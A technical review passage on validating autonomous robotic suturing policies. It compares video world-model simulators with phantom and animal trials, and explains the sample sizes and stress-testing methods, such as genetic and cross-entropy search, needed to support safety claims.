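Physics-based simulators get contact wrong too, but engineers can check the simulators' written rules against measurements. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (2026) argues that a world model is reliable only for combinations of scene and movement that its training data cover. A bad policy is likely to choose unusual movements, such as pushing the needle sideways through the pad, and the training data may not show what happens next. The world model could therefore be least reliable for the failures that matter most to safety.

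Two studies of non-surgical tasks found that world models can show a robot succeeding when it should fail. In *DreamTrue* (2026), the world models used for comparison generated successful completions after failed grasps, most clearly for policies with low success rates. *MiraBench* (2026) tested world models on tasks altered so that they should fail. One model still showed success in 60% of its clips, while another showed none. Each figure is based on about 30 clips.

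These errors do more harm when researchers train policies inside the simulator. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) warns that a policy may learn to exploit simulated contact that would not happen in reality. For example, a policy could learn to close the gripper beside the needle because the generated needle always jumps into the gripper. Picking the checkpoint with the best simulated score from among many carries a milder form of the same risk.

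The automatic judge can also be wrong. *RoboWorld* (2026) includes examples where a general vision-language model gave high scores to videos in which almost nothing had changed. Zbinden and colleagues' classifier is more specialised, and they checked it against human judgements. But a new world model may produce different anomalies, and Gamazo Tejero and colleagues report no such check for their videos.

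Neither surgical simulator outputs force readings, though the video may show the pad bending. A rough needle throw can therefore score as well as a gentle one, as it can on the physical pad.

*Contact-Stable Deformable Tissue Simulation Using Implicit Integration and Live-Pose Grasp Constraints* presents a physics-based simulator that reports contact force. Its stiffness values come from the literature because they could not be determined from video of tissue being lifted. The simulator does not model slipping, tearing or the pressure of the gripper's jaws. Checking its forces would require force measurements on real tissue.

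### Developers testing their own simulators

NVIDIA employees led the development and evaluation of both suturing simulators, working with colleagues at Johns Hopkins University on the first and the robot maker CMR Surgical on the second. The GR00T policies used in the tests are also NVIDIA's. The developers published unfavourable results, including the negative correlations, but they chose the tasks, policies and success criteria. No outside group appears to have repeated either comparison on its own robot.

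Developers' comparisons tend to favour their own models. *ProWorld* reports a correlation with real success rates of 0.95 for its own model, 0.67 for a version of NVIDIA's newer Cosmos 3 and 0.33 for a model called Ctrl-World. *PrimeSim* and *DreamTrue* also came out ahead in their developers' tests. These results may be correct, but developers know their own model best and usually tune it more carefully than its rivals.

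The closest thing to an outside check is a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues that includes one of the base models, Cosmos-Predict2.5. They compared success rates in seven world models with those in an ordinary simulator, using five policies on each of 20 two-armed tasks. The average correlation was 0.597 for the best world model and −0.083 for Cosmos-Predict2.5. Repeated runs in the ordinary simulator had a correlation of 0.942, so random variation explains little of the shortfall.

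They also compared the failures, which the published suturing comparisons do not do. In a task of arranging blocks by size, one policy failed while grasping the smallest block in 66% of the ordinary simulator's runs and while placing it in 16%. In the world model DreamDojo, the rates were 6% and 46%. A developer who relied on DreamDojo would have tried to improve placing, although the main problem was grasping.

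These tests involved no surgical tasks, and further training on suturing could make Cosmos-Predict2.5 much better at them. Other laboratories can now test this because NVIDIA has released the code and trained model for Cosmos-H-Dreams, but they would need to use their own robots. Nelson and colleagues note that cable stretch and wear differ between individual surgical robots, so a world model that has learned how one dVRK responds may wrongly predict how another will.

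## Results on physical phantoms and animal tissue

Tests on a physical robot capture how a pad bends, how thread tangles and how a needle slips in the gripper, without anyone having to model these effects. The most detailed results for learned suturing come from SutureBot. Haworth and colleagues recorded its 1,890 demonstrations on a dVRK, trained four policies on them and had each policy attempt ten complete stitches in a suture pad.

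### Success at each stage of the stitch

The four policies were ACT and three vision-language-action models (π0, GR00T N1 and OpenVLA-OFT), which are general-purpose robot policies built on networks pretrained on images and text. All four received images from the endoscope and two wrist cameras. A separate network used the endoscope image to choose the current task and passed it to the policy as a short instruction.

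In the table, a throw means driving the needle through both sides of the wound. A pull-through means pulling the needle free, with the thread behind it, and returning to the starting position within 60 seconds.

| Policy | Pickup | Throw | Pull-through | Knot | Whole stitch | Average insertion error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 1.5 mm |
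| π0 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1.9 mm |
| GR00T N1 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 2.3 mm |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | None measured |

A person reset the equipment after every failed task, so a policy could fail at one stage and still attempt the next. Only the whole-stitch column shows results without this help. ACT's four stage success rates multiply to 26%, close to the three complete stitches it made in ten attempts.

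Knot tying, which surgeons most often call the hardest part, was one of ACT's best stages, and the pull-through was its weak point. In SurgicAI's simulated scene, pulling the needle out was among the easier subtasks for image-based policies, while grasping was hard. The policies and success criteria differ too much to compare the rates directly, but the reversed order of difficulty suggests that relying on a simulator may lead researchers to focus on the wrong stage.

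ACT is by far the smallest of the four policies. Haworth and colleagues think it benefited from a small, fairly uniform dataset, and that the larger models gained little from pretraining on robots so unlike a dVRK. π0 completed 13 of 40 stage attempts with extra training on 20,000 recordings, mostly of gallbladder surgery, compared with 21 without it.

They also tried a diffusion policy, the type that Empleo and colleagues used in simulation, but could not get it to perform reasonably and left it out of the comparison. The problem may be in how they adapted it, but the benchmark is left without a result for this type of policy.

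### What marking the target changed

The program draws a blue dot and a green dot on the endoscope image to show the policy the entry and exit points that a person has selected. To measure how closely the needle followed them, the researchers used ink that shows up only under ultraviolet light:

1. They marked the two targets on the pad with an ultraviolet pen.
2. They switched on an ultraviolet lamp and selected the marks in the endoscope image.
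3. They switched the lamp off, which made the ink invisible, and let the policy sew.
4. They switched the lamp on again and measured the distance from each mark to the thread.

| Policy | Insertion error without dots | Insertion error with dots | Throws completed without dots | Throws completed with dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 3.2 mm | 1.3 mm | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| π0 | 3.9 mm | 1.0 mm | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

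The error fell by (3.2 − 1.3)/3.2 = 59% for ACT and by 74% for π0, which is the source of SutureBot's claim that its method improves accuracy by 59% to 74%. However, the policies without dots had no information about the target and aimed where the demonstrators usually had. The comparison therefore shows that the policies use the dots, which is useful, but not that they handle the needle better. The policies completed slightly fewer throws with the dots than without them.

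The evidence is also weaker for ACT, because Haworth and colleagues report that adding dots produced a statistically significant improvement in accuracy for π0 but not for ACT. In their later comparison of the four policies, π0 also used dots, but its error was 1.9 mm rather than 1.0 mm, so the lower figure may be partly due to chance. These averages exclude attempts that never pierced the pad.

The needle came out less accurately than it went in, with average exit errors of 2.0 mm for ACT and 2.4 mm for π0. Haworth and colleagues suggest that the policies lose track of the needle inside the pad because they use only the latest images. The entry angle also limits where the tip can emerge. Surgeons working on the bench also had trouble when the tip was hidden.

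### New wounds, light and tools

Haworth and colleagues then changed one part of the scene at a time. They used five wound shapes that were not in the training data, replaced the bright endoscope light with a dimmer lamp at the side, and swapped the left and right instruments. The table shows the total number of successes across the four stages, with ten attempts at each stage.

| Condition | ACT | π0 |
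|---|---|---|
| Same scene as in training | 30 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| New wounds | 18 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Darker light from the side | 19 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| Swapped instruments | 13 of 40 | 9 of 40 |

Neither policy completed a whole stitch in any of the changed scenes, but performance fell more in some stages than in others. With swapped instruments, ACT completed nine of ten throws, with an average insertion error of 1.1 mm, but picked up the needle only once. A test that started with the needle in the gripper, as the Danish simulation does, would not have revealed this failure.

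The endoscope and the pad stayed still throughout these trials. The bowel-grasping policy of Mazza and colleagues has been physically tested from new viewpoints, but SutureBot's policies have not. Haworth and colleagues also did not measure bite depth, tissue damage or thread tension, and they say the policies perform well below the level of expert surgeons.

### Missing the thread in depth

An assistant's job in suturing is simpler than the surgeon's. After each stitch in open surgery, the assistant takes hold of the trailing thread and keeps it taut while the surgeon places the next one. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* tested whether a low-cost robot arm, which never inserted the needle, could do this on a silicone skin pad.

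The researchers recorded 160 demonstrations, less than an hour of movement, using one camera on the arm and another at the side. They trained ACT, π0, SmolVLA (a smaller vision-language-action model) and a diffusion policy. Each policy had 20 trials, in which the robot had to grasp a thread that a person held still.

| Policy | Both cameras | Arm camera only | Side camera only | Both cameras, cluttered background |
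|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 50% | 20% | 40% | 10% |
| Diffusion policy | 65% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| SmolVLA | 65% | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| π0 | 75% | 45% | 15% | 50% |

With both cameras, the most common failure was a depth error, in which the gripper stopped short of the thread or went past it. This happened in 20% to 35% of trials, depending on the policy, and extra demonstrations did not eliminate it. The researchers think the images contain too little information about the distance to a thin, faint thread.

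For the single-camera tests, the researchers removed one view and retrained the policy. Without the side camera, depth errors rose to 40% to 65% of trials. Without the arm camera, the gripper missed to the left or right in 30% to 45% of trials. These results show what each view contributes, but because the policy was retrained, they do not show what happens when a camera moves.

A depth camera would help, but its measurements also contain errors. *SimRetract* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used one mounted on a robot's wrist, with a specified accuracy of 2% of the distance. At the working distance of 35 to 50 cm, its measurements could be off by 7 to 10 mm, which is more than the 5 mm tolerance for placing a needle in SurgicAI.

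The background test used the original policies, which had been trained with a blue surgical drape around the pad. When the researchers removed the drape, exposing the table and other equipment, the diffusion policy made no coherent attempt in 18 of 20 trials. ACT mostly misjudged the depth, possibly because it had learned to use the background as a reference.

The diffusion policy was also slow, taking 27.8 seconds on average to reach the thread, compared with 6.6 seconds for π0. A patient breathing 15 times a minute would take about seven breaths in 27.8 seconds.

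### Twenty-three stitches with a surgeon

In a final trial, a surgeon sewed five rounds of five stitches in a phantom while π0 handled the thread. The robot succeeded in 23 of the 25 stitches (92%), compared with 75% in the controlled test, because the surgeon could nudge the thread a few millimetres towards the gripper, as surgeons do with human assistants.

Both failures came on the last stitch of a round, when the gripper missed by so much that the surgeon had to put down an instrument and correct it. The researchers counted a round as successful only if all five stitches succeeded, so the robot completed three of five rounds. For a surgeon closing a long wound, this figure is at least as relevant as the 92% success rate for individual stitches, although five rounds are too few to estimate it well.

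### The same policies in simulation and on a phantom

Wang and colleagues made one of the few surgical comparisons with equal numbers of simulated and physical trials. In their task, the surgeon positions a retractor, an instrument that holds a wound open, and lets go once the robot has grasped its shaft. The robot must grasp the metal instrument without disturbing it, as a suturing robot must when it takes hold of a needle in tissue, although this task involves no needle or thread.

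The researchers trained π0 on 1,500 simulated demonstrations and none from the physical robot. A separate network finds the retractor in the camera image, and a mask blanks out everything else. The researchers also removed parts of this design one at a time and tried SmolVLA and ACT, for a total of ten policies. Each policy made 50 attempts in simulation and 50 on a draped phantom of the abdomen. The positions in the physical trials came from two surgeons and differed from those in simulation, so individual trials do not correspond.

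The next table shows six of the ten policies. In the last column, an attempt counts only if the tissue stayed where the surgeon had set it.

| Policy | Grasped, simulation | Grasped, phantom | Tissue stayed in place, phantom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 94% | 90% | 78% |
| Without recovery demonstrations | 80% | 78% | 34% |
| Without a straight final approach | 84% | 68% | 36% |
| Without smoothed movements | 86% | 54% | 42% |
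| Without the mask | 88% | 22% | 12% |
| ACT | 52% | 48% | 16% |

The full design lost only four percentage points on the phantom, so training in simulation alone can work for a large, rigid instrument. But the policy without the mask fell from 88% in simulation to 22% on the phantom, and its simulation results gave almost no indication of this drop.

Across all ten policies, the correlation between simulated and physical grasp rates is 0.36. The simulator's mean bias is 0.17, close to the 0.14 that Zbinden and colleagues found for their generated suturing videos. Leaving out the policy without the mask doubles the correlation to 0.72, so a single unusual policy can determine whether a simulator looks trustworthy.

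Different scoring rules may explain part of the gap. On the phantom, any contact with the retractor, the surgeon's hand or the phantom before the grasp counted as a miss, and such contact caused 29 of the 39 misses without the mask. In simulation, the gripper only had to close on the retractor and keep it from dropping 20 mm or more. An attempt with early contact could therefore pass in simulation but fail on the phantom.

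The simulator also poorly predicted how gently a design would treat tissue. It contained no soft tissue, so Wang and colleagues measured how far the tip of the retractor moved instead. Without the straight final approach, the tip moved a median of 5.5 mm, compared with 6.7 mm for the full design, although the mean was slightly higher. On the phantom, however, the tissue stayed in place less than half as often without the straight approach as with the full design. A suturing simulator with a rigid pad could likewise mislead developers about how gently a needle passes through both holes.

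### Bowel suturing in phantoms and live pigs

STAR has sewn living tissue, but it plans its stitches instead of learning them from demonstrations. The team glued fluorescent markers to the corners of the cut bowel so that a near-infrared camera could detect them even through blood. A projector cast striped patterns on the tissue, and a second camera used them to reconstruct the surface in three dimensions. The program located the markers on this surface and spaced the stitches between them.

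To reach the tissue during a pause in breathing, the robot starts moving at the time

*t* = *nT* − *d*/*v*

where *T* is the length of a breath, *n* counts the breaths, *d* is the distance to the stitch and *v* the average speed of the tool. At 14 breaths a minute, *T* is 4.3 seconds. A tool that has to travel 20 mm at 10 mm/s would set off 2.3 seconds into the breath. The needle fires in the following pause. Firing takes 0.5 seconds and the tissue stays still for 1.14 seconds, so the margin is 0.64 seconds.

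Saeidi and colleagues compared STAR with surgeons using either a da Vinci robot or conventional keyhole instruments. They counted a correction when STAR's operator had to adjust the position of a stitch, or when a surgeon inserted the needle and immediately withdrew it.

| Trial | Stitches | Corrections per stitch |
|---|---|---|
| STAR, five phantoms | 118 | 0.17 |
| Surgeons with a da Vinci, four phantoms | 139 | 0.44 |
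| Surgeons with conventional instruments, four phantoms | 111 | 1.03 |
| STAR, four live pigs | 86 | 0.34 |
| Surgeon with conventional instruments, one live pig | 21 | 0.43 |

STAR needed the fewest corrections on the phantoms and spaced its stitches most evenly. But it needed a person to notice and correct its bad stitches, which surgeons do themselves. An assistant also cleared loose thread out of the way before the robot tightened each stitch. In the pigs, the operator also fine-tuned the robot's starting position and approved the firing of the needle.

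Corrections per stitch doubled from the phantoms to the pigs, although the phantom tests included simulated breathing motion and the researchers deliberately shifted the bowel. Saeidi and colleagues list causes that the phantom did not reproduce: swollen tissue that did not fit in the tool's jaw, flexible skin that was pulled by the threads holding the bowel in place, gas leaking from the abdomen, and bending of the tool where it passed through the port. The average correction grew from 3.1 to 3.9 mm, and the largest was 8.2 mm.

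The pigs lived for a week before the team tested the joined bowel for leaks, raising the pressure to at most 1.2 psi (8.3 kPa). Two of STAR's four joins reached that limit, as did the surgeon's. The other two leaked at 0.12 and 0.23 psi. Saeidi and colleagues consider STAR's results comparable to those of expert surgeons, but the leak test supports this only weakly, because two joins leaked early and there was only one animal for comparison. Healing and inflammation looked similar in all five animals.

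### Eight gallbladders from pigs

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has the best success rate for a learned policy in a long surgical task. The robot clipped and cut the tubes that connect the gallbladder to the body, but did not suture. It succeeded without human help on all eight pig gallbladders tested, none of which were in its training data. The organs were ex vivo, so they did not bleed or move with breathing.

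*ImitateCholec*, a public dataset of the same procedure, divides this phase into 17 tasks. If each task succeeded 90% of the time, as ACT's pickups and knots did in SutureBot, and a single failure ended the procedure, about 17% of procedures would succeed (0.9¹⁷).

SRT-H reduces the problem by correcting mistakes as it works. Based on the scene, one network selects either a task instruction or a correction, such as moving the left gripper closer. A second network turns that instruction into movement. People recorded recoveries from failure to train the corrections, as they did for SutureBot.

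Videos on the project website of *SRT-H* (2025) show the gripper missing the gallbladder, and the clip applier overshooting its target or reaching for both tubes instead of one. Each time, the robot corrects the mistake and continues. The perfect score therefore includes errors that did no lasting harm on the bench. Correcting mistakes afterwards would work less well for suturing, because a misplaced needle has already made a hole.

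SRT-H also had about 18,000 demonstrations from more than 30 gallbladders, nearly ten times as many as SutureBot. The difference in results may come partly from the amount of data and partly from the easier task. Eight successes leave much uncertainty about how often the robot would fail.

### Failures that simulated suturing leaves out

*STITCH 2.0* (2025) reports that in physical tests with a dVRK and a 40 mm needle, some grasps missed because the system had estimated the needle's position incorrectly. A person sometimes had to straighten the needle after a hand-over. Empleo and colleagues simulated a dropped needle, but a needle that turns slightly in the gripper's jaws is harder to notice. The turn sends the tip off course even when the gripper follows the right path.

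Thread tangling was another failure in *STITCH 2.0*, and in one example a person had to free the thread from the gripper before the robot could continue. The Danish simulation may not include thread. To reproduce these failures, it would need thread with realistic friction and knots.

**Cable slack and bending.** None of these studies measured cable slack separately, so nobody knows how many of SutureBot's failures it caused. In a related problem, Saeidi and colleagues could not calculate how hard STAR's bending tool pressed on the bowel. The tool's force sensor sits on the robot arm, outside the body, and measures six quantities, but seven unknowns remained after they subtracted the tool's weight, four from the port and three from the tissue. A simulator can provide that force directly, which makes it easy to design a safeguard that depends on a measurement the physical robot does not have.

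**Fluids.** Kim and colleagues added red dye to imitate blood, which was absent from their training data. They report that the policy still performed well. The dye reproduces the colour of blood, but not the way blood keeps flowing or clots on the instruments. Haworth and colleagues expect imitation blood to reduce the success of their suturing policies but have not tested this.

A simulator could supply many different tissues cheaply, but only if its developers build in the variation. *Simulation of Surgical Suturing Using Position-Based Dynamics and the Material Point Method*, for example, leaves variation in the tissue's appearance and mechanical properties to future work.

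## How many trials a safety claim needs, and how to choose them

Most success rates reported for learned suturing come from eight to 50 trials, and another set of trials would have given somewhat different rates. The safety claims these rates can support depend on the number of trials and on how the researchers chose the conditions.

### What a small sample establishes

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with a result. For ten successes in 20 trials, it runs from about 27% to 73%, so the policy might usually fail or usually succeed. *SUFIA-BC* (Moghani, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) ran 20 trials for each camera change, so any measured rate near 50% is about this uncertain.

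A perfect score leaves uncertainty too. A policy with a true success rate *s* succeeds in all of *n* independent trials with probability *s*ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the one-sided lower bound:

*s* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

The SRT-H gallbladder experiment had eight successes in eight trials, which puts the lower bound on the true success rate at 69%, so a robot that fails almost one time in three could still have produced that result.

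Comparing two policies takes many trials. In SutureBot, ACT completed three of ten whole stitches and π0 completed none. If the two policies were equally good, all three successes would still go to the same policy about one time in five. Researchers need roughly 90 trials in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in success rate from 70% to 50% after a camera shift.

### Three thousand trials without a failure

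Safety claims usually concern rare failures. If a policy fails with probability *p*, it gets through *n* independent trials without failing with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, this probability must be at most 0.05, so

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free trials, 95% confidence | Failure-free trials, 99% confidence |
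|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10 | 29 | 44 |
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Allowing for one failure raises the number of trials needed from 2,995 to about 4,740. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives a more general bound, Hoeffding's inequality, which would require about 1.8 million failure-free runs for the same claim. The exact calculation behind the 2,995 figure needs far fewer because it uses the fact that each trial either succeeds or fails.

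At SutureBot's limit of two minutes per needle throw, 2,995 physical throws could take 100 hours, not counting resets. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 per stitch is not an especially strict target, since it gives a 2.4% chance of at least one failure over 24 stitches in a bowel.

A good policy can also fail the test. One that fails on average once in 10,000 trials, ten times better than required, still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 2,995 runs. Repeated attempts make the opposite error, passing a policy that isn't safe enough, more likely. A policy that fails on average once in 1,000 trials has a 5% chance of passing, but if developers test ten such policies, the chance that at least one passes is 40%.

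### What the calculation assumes

The formula treats every trial as independent. Suppose a team runs 30 simulated scenes 100 times each. Runs in the same scene tend to succeed or fail together, so they carry less information than 3,000 separate scenes. Statisticians approximate the effective sample size as

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

where *m* is the number of runs per scene and ρ the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 runs are worth about 275. If none fails, they support a failure rate below roughly 1 in 90.

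The test conditions also have to represent the intended use. If surgeons turn the endoscope by more than 5 degrees in 5% of insertions, and the policy fails in half of those, its failure rate in use is at least 2.5%. A test with a fixed camera could run for a million trials without producing any of those failures.

The test must also count the right events as failures, including a torn wound when the needle still comes out on the other side.

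### Why more runs do not correct the simulator

A simulated success rate differs from the real one for two reasons: chance, and errors in the simulator. Only the effect of chance shrinks as the number of runs grows. In their first video-based suturing simulator, Zbinden and colleagues found an average overestimate of 14 percentage points. Take a policy with a real success rate of 50% that a simulator puts at 64%:

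| Simulated runs | Approximate 95% interval | Includes the real rate of 50%? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 43% to 85% | Yes |
| 100 | 55% to 73% | No |
| 100,000 | 63.7% to 64.3% | No |

With more runs, the team becomes more certain of a wrong number.

A team could try to measure the simulator's error and subtract it, but this takes physical trials. Zbinden and colleagues ran 240, which would leave a success rate near 50% uncertain by about 6 percentage points in each direction. To claim fewer than 1 failure in 1,000, the team would need to know the simulator's error to within a tenth of a percentage point. That would take thousands of physical trials, which the simulator was supposed to replace.

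### Picked by hand, on a grid, at random or by search

Empleo and colleagues chose their disturbances by hand. This is a sensible way to test whether an alarm can respond at all, but it gives no failure rate because nobody knows how often such disturbances occur in surgery. Hand-picked tests can be more systematic. *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* (2015) describes software that starts from a list of hazard scenarios and injects faults into the RAVEN II, a research surgical robot, while replaying an operator's recorded movements.

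A grid covers combinations of test conditions evenly, for example by pairing every camera angle with every tissue displacement. It shows where performance starts to drop, but the number of combinations grows quickly as more quantities are varied. With five values per quantity, two quantities give 25 combinations and ten give almost ten million.

Sampling test conditions at random from a clinical distribution is the most direct way to estimate how often a policy would fail in use. The distribution could come from recordings of how surgeons move the endoscope and how far tissue shifts. This method needs many runs to find rare failures. An adaptive search finds them faster by using earlier results to choose the next conditions.

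*Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to choose test cases for the same surgical task, namely a grid, random sampling and a search. In the task, a simulated robot withdraws a needle from an eye through an entry channel with a radius of 0.5 mm. A run counts as a failure if the needle's tip enters the eye wall outside this channel or if the simulation crashes. The tests varied the needle's depth and two of its angles. The search was a genetic algorithm, which combines and slightly alters earlier test cases, favouring those that look most dangerous.

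| Choice of starting positions | Runs | Failed | Grid cells visited | Failure patterns found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 18,412 | 3.4% | 52% | 6 of 7 |
| Grid | 5,075 | 9.0% | 100% | 3 of 7 |
| Genetic search | 18,412 | 89.5% | 12% | 7 of 7 |

(The random and genetic tests each consisted of four batches of 4,603 runs, and the share of cells visited is the average per batch.)

The same controller failed in 3%, 9% or 89% of runs, depending on how the researchers chose the starting positions. None of these is a clinical failure rate, because even the random positions did not follow the distribution of needle positions in real operations.

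The grid missed four failure patterns although it visited every cell, because two starting positions in the same cell can lead to different failures. The grid also had fewer runs, and some patterns were so rare that random sampling found them only one to five times in 18,412 runs. The genetic search had an advantage because the researchers started it with what they had learned from earlier tests.

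The genetic search also revealed a known software fault that appears only when two motors approach their limits. Random tests gave almost the same failure rate with the fault (3.33%) as without it (3.39%), while the genetic search gave 91.3% with the fault and 89.5% without it. A suturing team could use such a comparison to help check whether a new version of a policy has fixed a weakness.

### An adaptive search step by step

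Corso and colleagues separate three goals: finding any failure, finding the most likely one, and estimating how often failures occur. The cross-entropy method, which they survey, is used to estimate how often failures occur and finds many failures in the process.

Suppose the only disturbance is the endoscope's rotation away from its training position, which follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 degrees. A needle that enters more than 5 mm from its target counts as a failure. The policy fails whenever the camera has turned more than 6 degrees to the right, but the testers do not know that. The failure rate is 0.135%, or about 1 in 740, so 1,000 ordinary runs would produce one or two failures.

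The search needs a score that shows how close each run came to failing. Here it can be 5 mm minus the entry error. A plain pass or fail would not show which successful runs were nearly failures. The search then goes as follows:

1. The program draws 1,000 camera angles from the clinical distribution and simulates an insertion with each.
2. It keeps the 100 runs with the worst scores. In these, the camera turned at least 2.6 degrees to the right, and 3.5 degrees on average.
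3. It moves the centre of the sampling distribution to 3.5 degrees and runs another 1,000 insertions. About 107 of them fail.
4. It moves the centre again, to a weighted average of the failures. Angles that are more common in surgery get more weight, so the new centre is about 6.6 degrees.
5. It runs a final 1,000 insertions, of which about 610 fail.

For simplicity, the example keeps the standard deviation at 2 degrees throughout, although the method can adjust it too.

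To turn the 610 failures into a clinical failure rate, the program corrects for having looked in dangerous places:

*P̂* = (1/*N*) Σ *F*<sub>i</sub> *p*(*x*<sub>i</sub>) / *q*(*x*<sub>i</sub>)

*F*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if run *i* failed and 0 otherwise, *p* is the clinical distribution, and *q* is the distribution used in the search. A turn of 6.5 degrees is about 200 times rarer under *p* than under *q*, so a failure at that angle counts as 0.005 of a failure. The 610 failures together count as about 1.35, so the estimated failure rate is 1.35/1,000 = 0.135%. The standard error is about 6% of the estimate. Ordinary random sampling would need about 220,000 runs to match that precision, compared with 3,000 for the whole search.

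The result depends heavily on the assumed distribution. If surgeons turn the camera with a standard deviation of 3 degrees, the failure rate is 2.3%, 17 times as high. A search can also converge on one kind of failure and miss another. If the policy also failed beyond 6 degrees to the left, a final round centred on 6.6 degrees to the right would almost certainly include no left turns that large, and the estimate would be half the true rate. Corso and colleagues describe combining the weighted estimate with an ordinary random sample, which limits the error from a badly chosen *q*.

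Failures are harder to search for when tissue moves throughout an insertion, because each run involves a sequence of disturbances. Adaptive stress testing searches these sequences with reinforcement learning. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) explains that the method looks for the most likely failure. In Corso and colleagues' version, a sequence scores higher when its disturbances are more probable, and it is penalized if it ends without a failure. A 20 mm jump of the tissue might make any policy miss, but a 3 mm slide just after the policy has taken in an image would score higher if it also caused a miss.

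Even if a search finds the single most likely failure, many less likely failures may still add up to a high failure rate. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) notes that methods that search for failures generally cannot prove that there are none, so a search that finds nothing does not prove that the system is safe.

Searching for failures in a detailed simulator takes a lot of computation. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) found self-driving car failures in a simple simulator and then adapted them to a detailed one, which took far fewer detailed runs. A suturing team could similarly search with a simulated rigid pad and then repeat the worst cases with simulated soft tissue, although the rigid pad would not reveal failures that depend on stretching.

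### Surgical searches and non-surgical camera benchmarks

There are few surgical examples of automated test generation. Jiang, Li and colleagues tested a programmed controller without camera images or moving tissue, and did not check the failures on a physical robot. They also describe a 2025 system by Lin and colleagues that combines a test generator for autonomous needle insertion with a simulator, a physical robot and a monitor that runs during the test. Jiang, Li and colleagues suggest extending their own method to vision-language-action models, but point out that varying geometry alone would not cover changes in the image or in the policy's recent history. No published search of this kind appears to have tested a learned suturing policy.

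Researchers have gone further with general-purpose robots. *In-Simulation Testing of Deep Learning Vision Models in Autonomous Robotic Manipulators* (2024), a non-surgical study of camera-guided arms, found that a genetic search outperformed random testing by a growing margin as the runs went on.

The largest systematic camera tests are also non-surgical. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 10,030 simulated household-type tasks that varies seven things, including lighting, object positions and the camera. It moves the camera up to twice as far away, shifts it around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees, or turns it on the spot by 2 to 10 degrees. In the main comparison, π0's success rate fell from 94.2% to 15.8% when the camera changed. OpenVLA-OFT, which used a wrist camera, fell from 97.1% to 59.7%, and a version without one fell from 95.3% to 16.8%. Moghani and colleagues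 also found a benefit from wrist cameras in simulated surgical tasks.

An average over all disturbances can hide this weakness. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a success rate of 87.8% for its policy on the whole benchmark but 60.9% under camera changes. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a policy that ranked fourth of 14 overall succeeded in only 9.8% of the camera tests. Results can also vary widely between types of camera change. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a policy trained from one viewpoint had success rates of 1.1%, 13.2% and 45.7% on the benchmark's three types. Training on matched pairs of views and requiring the policy to act consistently in both raised the average from 16.8% to 87.2%.

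Fei and colleagues also combined disturbances in pairs, with 2,000 trials per condition. If two disturbances acted independently, the success rate with both would be

*s*<sub>both</sub> = *s*<sub>1</sub> *s*<sub>2</sub> / *s*<sub>0</sub>

where *s*<sub>0</sub> is the undisturbed rate and *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> are the rates with one disturbance each. With 90% undisturbed and 60% for each disturbance alone, the prediction is 40%. The policy they tested consistently did worse than such predictions. These were household tasks, but the result is a good reason to test a suturing policy with a moved camera and moving tissue together, which none of the suturing studies has done.

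### A test plan for needle insertion

A plan for the insertion task could combine the methods, since each answers a different question. The numbers here are illustrative.

| Stage | Conditions | Runs | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Camera turned by 0, 2, 5 or 10 degrees; pad still, or moved by 2, 5 or 10 mm either before contact or with the needle inside | 28 combinations × 100 = 2,800 | Where does performance drop, and do the disturbances make each other worse? |
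| Search | Continuous camera angles, and pad movements of any size and timing | 3,000 | Which likely disturbances cause harm? |
| Random sample | Drawn from recorded camera and tissue movements | 2,995 | Is the simulated failure rate below 1 in 1,000? |
| Physical trials | Drawn from the same recordings | 59 | Is the physical failure rate below 1 in 20? |

With 100 runs per combination, a success rate of 50% has an interval of about 40% to 60%, which is narrow enough to reveal a large drop. The team could then add runs near the boundary between success and failure. *ROBOGATE* (2026), a non-surgical method, does this and fits a risk model that engineers can use to set operating limits. For suturing, one such limit might be the largest camera turn at which the policy is allowed to start.

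Developers can use the grid and the search to improve the policy. Before drawing the random sample, they should freeze the policy, the alarm threshold and the definition of failure. If they change the policy after seeing the results, they need a new sample.

Each run should record more than completion:

| Measurement | What to record |
|---|---|
| Entry error | Distance in millimetres between the target and the puncture, including runs that miss the pad |
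| Tissue force | Highest force during the run, with the sideways part listed separately |
| Alarm delay | Time from the disturbance to the alarm in each run, along with missed and false alarms |
| Harm | Tears, extra punctures, a needle pulled out early or dropped, and force above a limit set in advance |
| Completion | Whether the needle passed through both sides of the wound |

Measuring force requires a simulator that models soft tissue, and any force limit has to come from measurements on real tissue. Testing for tears requires either a simulator that models them or physical trials.

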